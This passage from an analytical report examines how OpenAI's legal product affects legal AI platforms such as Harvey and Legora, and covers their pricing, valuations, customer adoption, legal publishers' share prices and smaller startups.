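In *Director of Innovation at large law firm on why firms adopt Harvey*, Asplund interviewed an anonymous buyer at a large US firm that had built its own AI tool and connected it to internal systems. Any lawyer there could use it for questions and drafting, and it cost less than subscribing everyone to one of the big platforms. The buyer said licences for the whole firm cost more than they were worth, so the firm limited Harvey and Legora to 5 to 20 seats in particular practice groups. This suggests that if ChatGPT or Claude becomes the tool every lawyer has, the platforms could survive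 but remain much smaller than their valuations imply.

Sacra reports that small trials of Legora have grown into firm-wide use at firms such as Linklaters. However, Legora averages only about 58 users per customer (140,000 divided by 2,400). Small legal departments pull that average down, but it suggests that firm-wide use is still far from universal.

Legora's price also looks reasonable. Its recurring revenue is about $1,400 a year per user, which is probably less than many of its largest customers charge for two hours of a partner's time. OpenAI hasn't published a price for Astra for Law, so the argument that it will win on price is still untested.

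### What might keep customers on a platform

A platform can offer several companies' models under one contract. Legora runs on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Legora is reportedly chasing a $10bn valuation*. Having a choice of models is useful because the newest isn't always better, as GPT-6 Astra's score on Vals AI's research test suggests. A firm could get some of that choice by subscribing to two assistants, but it would have to run its own tests to know when to switch.

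Harvey has gone further by training its own model, Tenet, starting from Kimi K3, an open-weight model made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Harvey also sends each task to the cheapest model that can do it well. If Tenet can handle routine document review, Harvey will pay OpenAI less and be less exposed to a price rise.

The platforms also sell prepared steps for common legal tasks, but these draw the same criticism that the platforms make of chatbots. The buyer in Asplund's interview found drafting tools for a single practice area better than Harvey or Legora. Former lawyers from that area had helped build the tools, which asked better follow-up questions. This suggests that legal expertise still improves a product, which is encouraging for companies competing with plain ChatGPT but less so for those that want to serve every kind of lawyer.

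Both leaders are nevertheless expanding beyond legal work. Harvey is moving into tax and accounting, and Artificial Lawyer reported that Legora is moving into audit, tax, compliance and risk. These fields give them more potential customers, but their legal expertise will help them less there.

Support may be a stronger reason to stay. The anonymous buyer looked first at whether a vendor would train users, including in individual sessions, and keep helping after the sale. The buyer's own team also checked usage reports and moved licences from lawyers who had stopped using them to others on a waiting list. Even so, about half a dozen junior lawyers who had said they couldn't live without one tool stopped using it after the trial. The team and the vendor then demonstrated it to other groups, and the firm almost quadrupled its licences within a year.

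OpenAI has sent engineers into individual firms, but doing so for thousands of customers would be expensive. Legora has more than 1,000 employees in 18 offices and earns roughly $200,000 in recurring revenue per employee, which has to cover salaries, offices and the models. It is unclear whether Legora or Harvey makes a profit.

Access to a firm's own documents gives legal AI platforms less of an advantage than it did a year ago. ChatGPT can now search iManage and NetDocuments through plugins, and the buyer's firm had connected its own tool to its internal systems. Platforms no longer have special access to that material, though they can still organise it better.

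Neutrality matters to firms whose clients compete with OpenAI or are suing it. Harvey only partly solves their problem, because it may pass a client's documents to OpenAI's models unless the firm can exclude those models. Still, Microsoft's legal department was a Harvey customer in September, five months after Microsoft released a legal tool for Word, so it evidently found something in Harvey that Microsoft's software didn't offer.

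Clients can also decide which product a firm buys. The buyer thought Harvey was ahead of Legora mainly because clients had heard of it and asked for it by name. That advantage is not very secure, because the same clients have also heard of ChatGPT. All this comes from one person at one firm, and other firms may buy differently, but it is still more informative than the vendors' explanations of their success.

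### Events after 17 September

Legora's funding round on 21 October was the largest known test of investors' confidence after the launch. Atreides Management led it, and the new investors included Fidelity, Capital Group and J.P. Morgan. They valued Legora at $8.8 billion, 57% more than investors had in April.

In August Legora was reportedly seeking a valuation of more than $10 billion, but the valuation it received was at least 12% lower. Harvey received the $15.5 billion valuation reported during its talks, but it finished its round before OpenAI launched Astra for Law. The launch could have made Legora's investors more cautious.

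Other explanations are plausible. The August figure came from unnamed sources, and a company may begin negotiations by asking for more than it expects to get. Google and Thomson Reuters also released products in the meantime. Legora's ratio of valuation to recurring revenue fell from about 56 in April to 44 in October, but Harvey's had already fallen from about 55 to 39 between March and early September. The drop at Legora therefore looks more like a general decline as the companies grow than a reaction to OpenAI.

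Customer numbers are no clearer. Legora kept growing after OpenAI's announcement, from 2,100 customers in September to more than 2,400 by 21 October. But the buyer in Asplund's interview said that it usually takes about six months to get from the first serious demonstration to the start of a trial, with security checks taking the longest. Many of Legora's new customers had therefore probably nearly finished choosing when Astra for Law appeared. A firm that began evaluating OpenAI's product on launch day would not normally start a trial until March 2027, and most firms could not request access until 17 November.

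Companies' legal departments may give an earlier indication, because OpenAI is now selling to them too. They made up more than 40% of Legora's new customers in the third quarter, but that quarter ended only 13 days after the launch. The fourth-quarter figure will be more useful, especially if Legora also reports how many existing customers renewed and what they paid.

Several other events affected the market that autumn:

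| Date | Event | Connection to Astra for Law |
|---|---|---|
| 17–18 September | Harvey, Legora and other vendors connect to ChatGPT | Direct |
| October | Microsoft launches its own legal product | A rival launch that builds on work from before September |
| October | Wolters Kluwer adds drafting to its legal AI product, Libra | No clear connection |
| October | A law firm brings an antitrust case against Thomson Reuters | Concerns an older acquisition |
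| 21 October | Legora raises $550 million | Possible effect on the price, but no clear evidence |
| 27 October | Latham and Harvey announce a fund formation product | No clear connection, though Latham works with OpenAI too |
| November | Reports emerge of Harvey's early talks about going public | No clear connection |
| 17 November | OpenAI lets companies' legal departments request access | Direct |
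| December | Wolters Kluwer extends Libra to France and Spain | Little overlap, because OpenAI's index covers US law |

The plugins are the best-supported effect of OpenAI's launch, although vendors that already worked with OpenAI's rivals might eventually have connected to ChatGPT without it. Harvey's work with Latham is weak evidence that firms were turning away from OpenAI, since Latham was also working with OpenAI.

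So many products launched within a few months that OpenAI's effect would be hard to isolate even with complete sales figures. A firm that delayed buying Harvey in October might have been waiting for Astra for Law, Google's product, Microsoft's product, or the next general model, which Harvey could use too.

### The share prices of legal publishers

Earlier in the year, investors responded to Anthropic's first legal plugin by selling shares in legal publishers. On 3 February, Thomson Reuters fell 16%, RELX 14% and Wolters Kluwer 13%, according to Morningstar's *Thomson Reuters, RELX, and Wolters Stocks Crushed*. RELX owns LexisNexis, and Wolters Kluwer is a Dutch publisher of legal and other professional information.

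The fall was surprisingly large, since the plugin mainly reviewed contracts and included no case law library. Artificial Lawyer's *Claude Crash Impact on Thomson Reuters + LexisNexis is Irrational* (2026) argued that it made little sense to sell shares in companies with so much legal data. Morningstar's *Thomson Reuters Shares Slide After Anthropic Unveils AI Tool Targeting Legal-Workflow Business* explained that the danger was greater to Thomson Reuters' software for automating legal tasks, which the company was relying on for growth, than to its database.

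Morningstar's explanation is more convincing than the idea that investors simply panicked. Lawyers could keep paying for Westlaw but buy contract review from Anthropic. Thomson Reuters would then grow more slowly than investors had expected, and its shares would be worth less.

The plugin was also only part of the problem. A news report reposted by LexisNexis put Thomson Reuters' shares down 33% so far that year, after a fall of about 22% in 2025. The shares fell 16% on 3 February, so they must already have lost about 20% in January. The same report quoted Morgan Stanley analysts as saying that investors were worried about competition from "specialized AI tools", which would include Harvey and Legora as well as anything Anthropic sold. *Relx, Wolters Kluwer tumble on Claude legal plug-in*, an undated market report by Indyk and Masoni that was probably from earlier on 3 February, put Wolters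 Kluwer's shares 58% below their peak of a year before.

Private investors were much more optimistic about legal AI. Law Gazette pointed out that Harvey and Legora were negotiating new funding at much higher valuations while the publishers' shares were still low. Perhaps investors expected the startups to take business from the publishers. Also, Thomson Reuters shareholders can sell on bad news, but a startup's valuation comes only from the few investors who chose to buy, and nobody revises it until the next round.

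Logue (2026) wrote in *RELX, Thomson Reuters, Wolters Kluwer H1 2026* that all three publishers grew faster in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, and that investors were pricing in a collapse that was not happening. He still saw a danger from the largest technology companies, whose AI was only slightly worse than the publishers' tools and cost a fraction as much. RELX said in its *First half results 2026 transcript* (2026) that it expected growth in its legal business to keep improving and that AI was helping it launch products faster.

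These results don't settle the question, because large firms often sign multi-year contracts with publishers. A firm that decided in February to replace a publisher's AI tool might keep paying for it until 2027 or later.

RELX's shares had partly recovered by late August. According to Stock Analysis' *RELX PLC (RELX)*, the US-listed shares then cost about $38, which was 38% above their lowest price of the previous year but about 20% below their highest. In *Relx brushes off saaspocalypse with good first half as derating looks overdone*, Quilter thought the earlier fall had gone too far but expected fears about AI to last much longer.

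It is unclear how the three companies' shares moved on 17 and 18 September, when investors first learned of Astra for Law. Any movement would need careful interpretation, because Thomson Reuters was a partner in the launch even though OpenAI's search index competes with Westlaw more directly than Anthropic's plugin did. Investors also had seven months to lower their expectations, so the shares might have moved less than they did in February even if the threat to the publishers was greater.

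Wolters Kluwer was improving Libra before OpenAI had a legal product. ABC Bourse's *Wolters Kluwer relie lois et jurisprudence dans Libra* (2026) reported an upgrade on 24 August that linked statutes to court decisions. The company added drafting in October, according to Wolters Kluwer (2026). That release could easily look like a response to OpenAI even if it was already planned. In December, the company also connected Libra to Kleos, its software for managing a law practice.

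### Smaller startups

When Newcomer asked Harvey's Winston Weinberg whether clients were choosing between Harvey and Legora, he replied, "And like 30 others." Many of these companies serve one kind of lawyer or do one job. EvenUp works on personal injury claims, Darrow on class actions and Spellbook on drafting and reviewing contracts.

OpenAI's launch probably threatens some legal AI companies more than others. Spellbook has many large competitors, because contract review is the first legal job that Anthropic and Microsoft chose, and GPT-6 Astra can do it without a special index. A personal injury product might need to estimate what an injury is worth from medical records and past settlements. General models can read the records, but the settlements are often confidential, so a company that has collected them has data OpenAI can't easily buy.

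A simple feature on a larger platform can make a separate product unnecessary. Lambert described a new Legora tool that could build a regulatory tracker for a given industry and country in about a minute. These trackers had been the most common kind of generative AI project at law firms, which often gave them to clients for free. A startup selling only a tracker would now have to compete with a feature that Legora's customers already had.

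Small startups also find it harder to sell to large firms. The anonymous buyer's firm mostly avoided new vendors and investigated who was funding them. The six-month evaluation costs a startup far more, relative to its size, than it costs OpenAI. A startup with the best tool for a practice group may run short of money before the firm's security team finishes its review.

Selling the company is one alternative. Harvey bought Guardrails AI, which makes security software for AI agents, in September, and Legora had bought Graceview, which tracks regulation, in May. Publishers have also bought startups. Law360's *Thomson Reuters Hit With Antitrust Case Over 'Killer' AI Deal* reported that a California law firm had accused Thomson Reuters of buying the research startup Casetext for $650 million and then closing its platform to protect Westlaw. If the case succeeds, publishers will probably be more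 cautious about buying research startups, which would then have fewer potential buyers.
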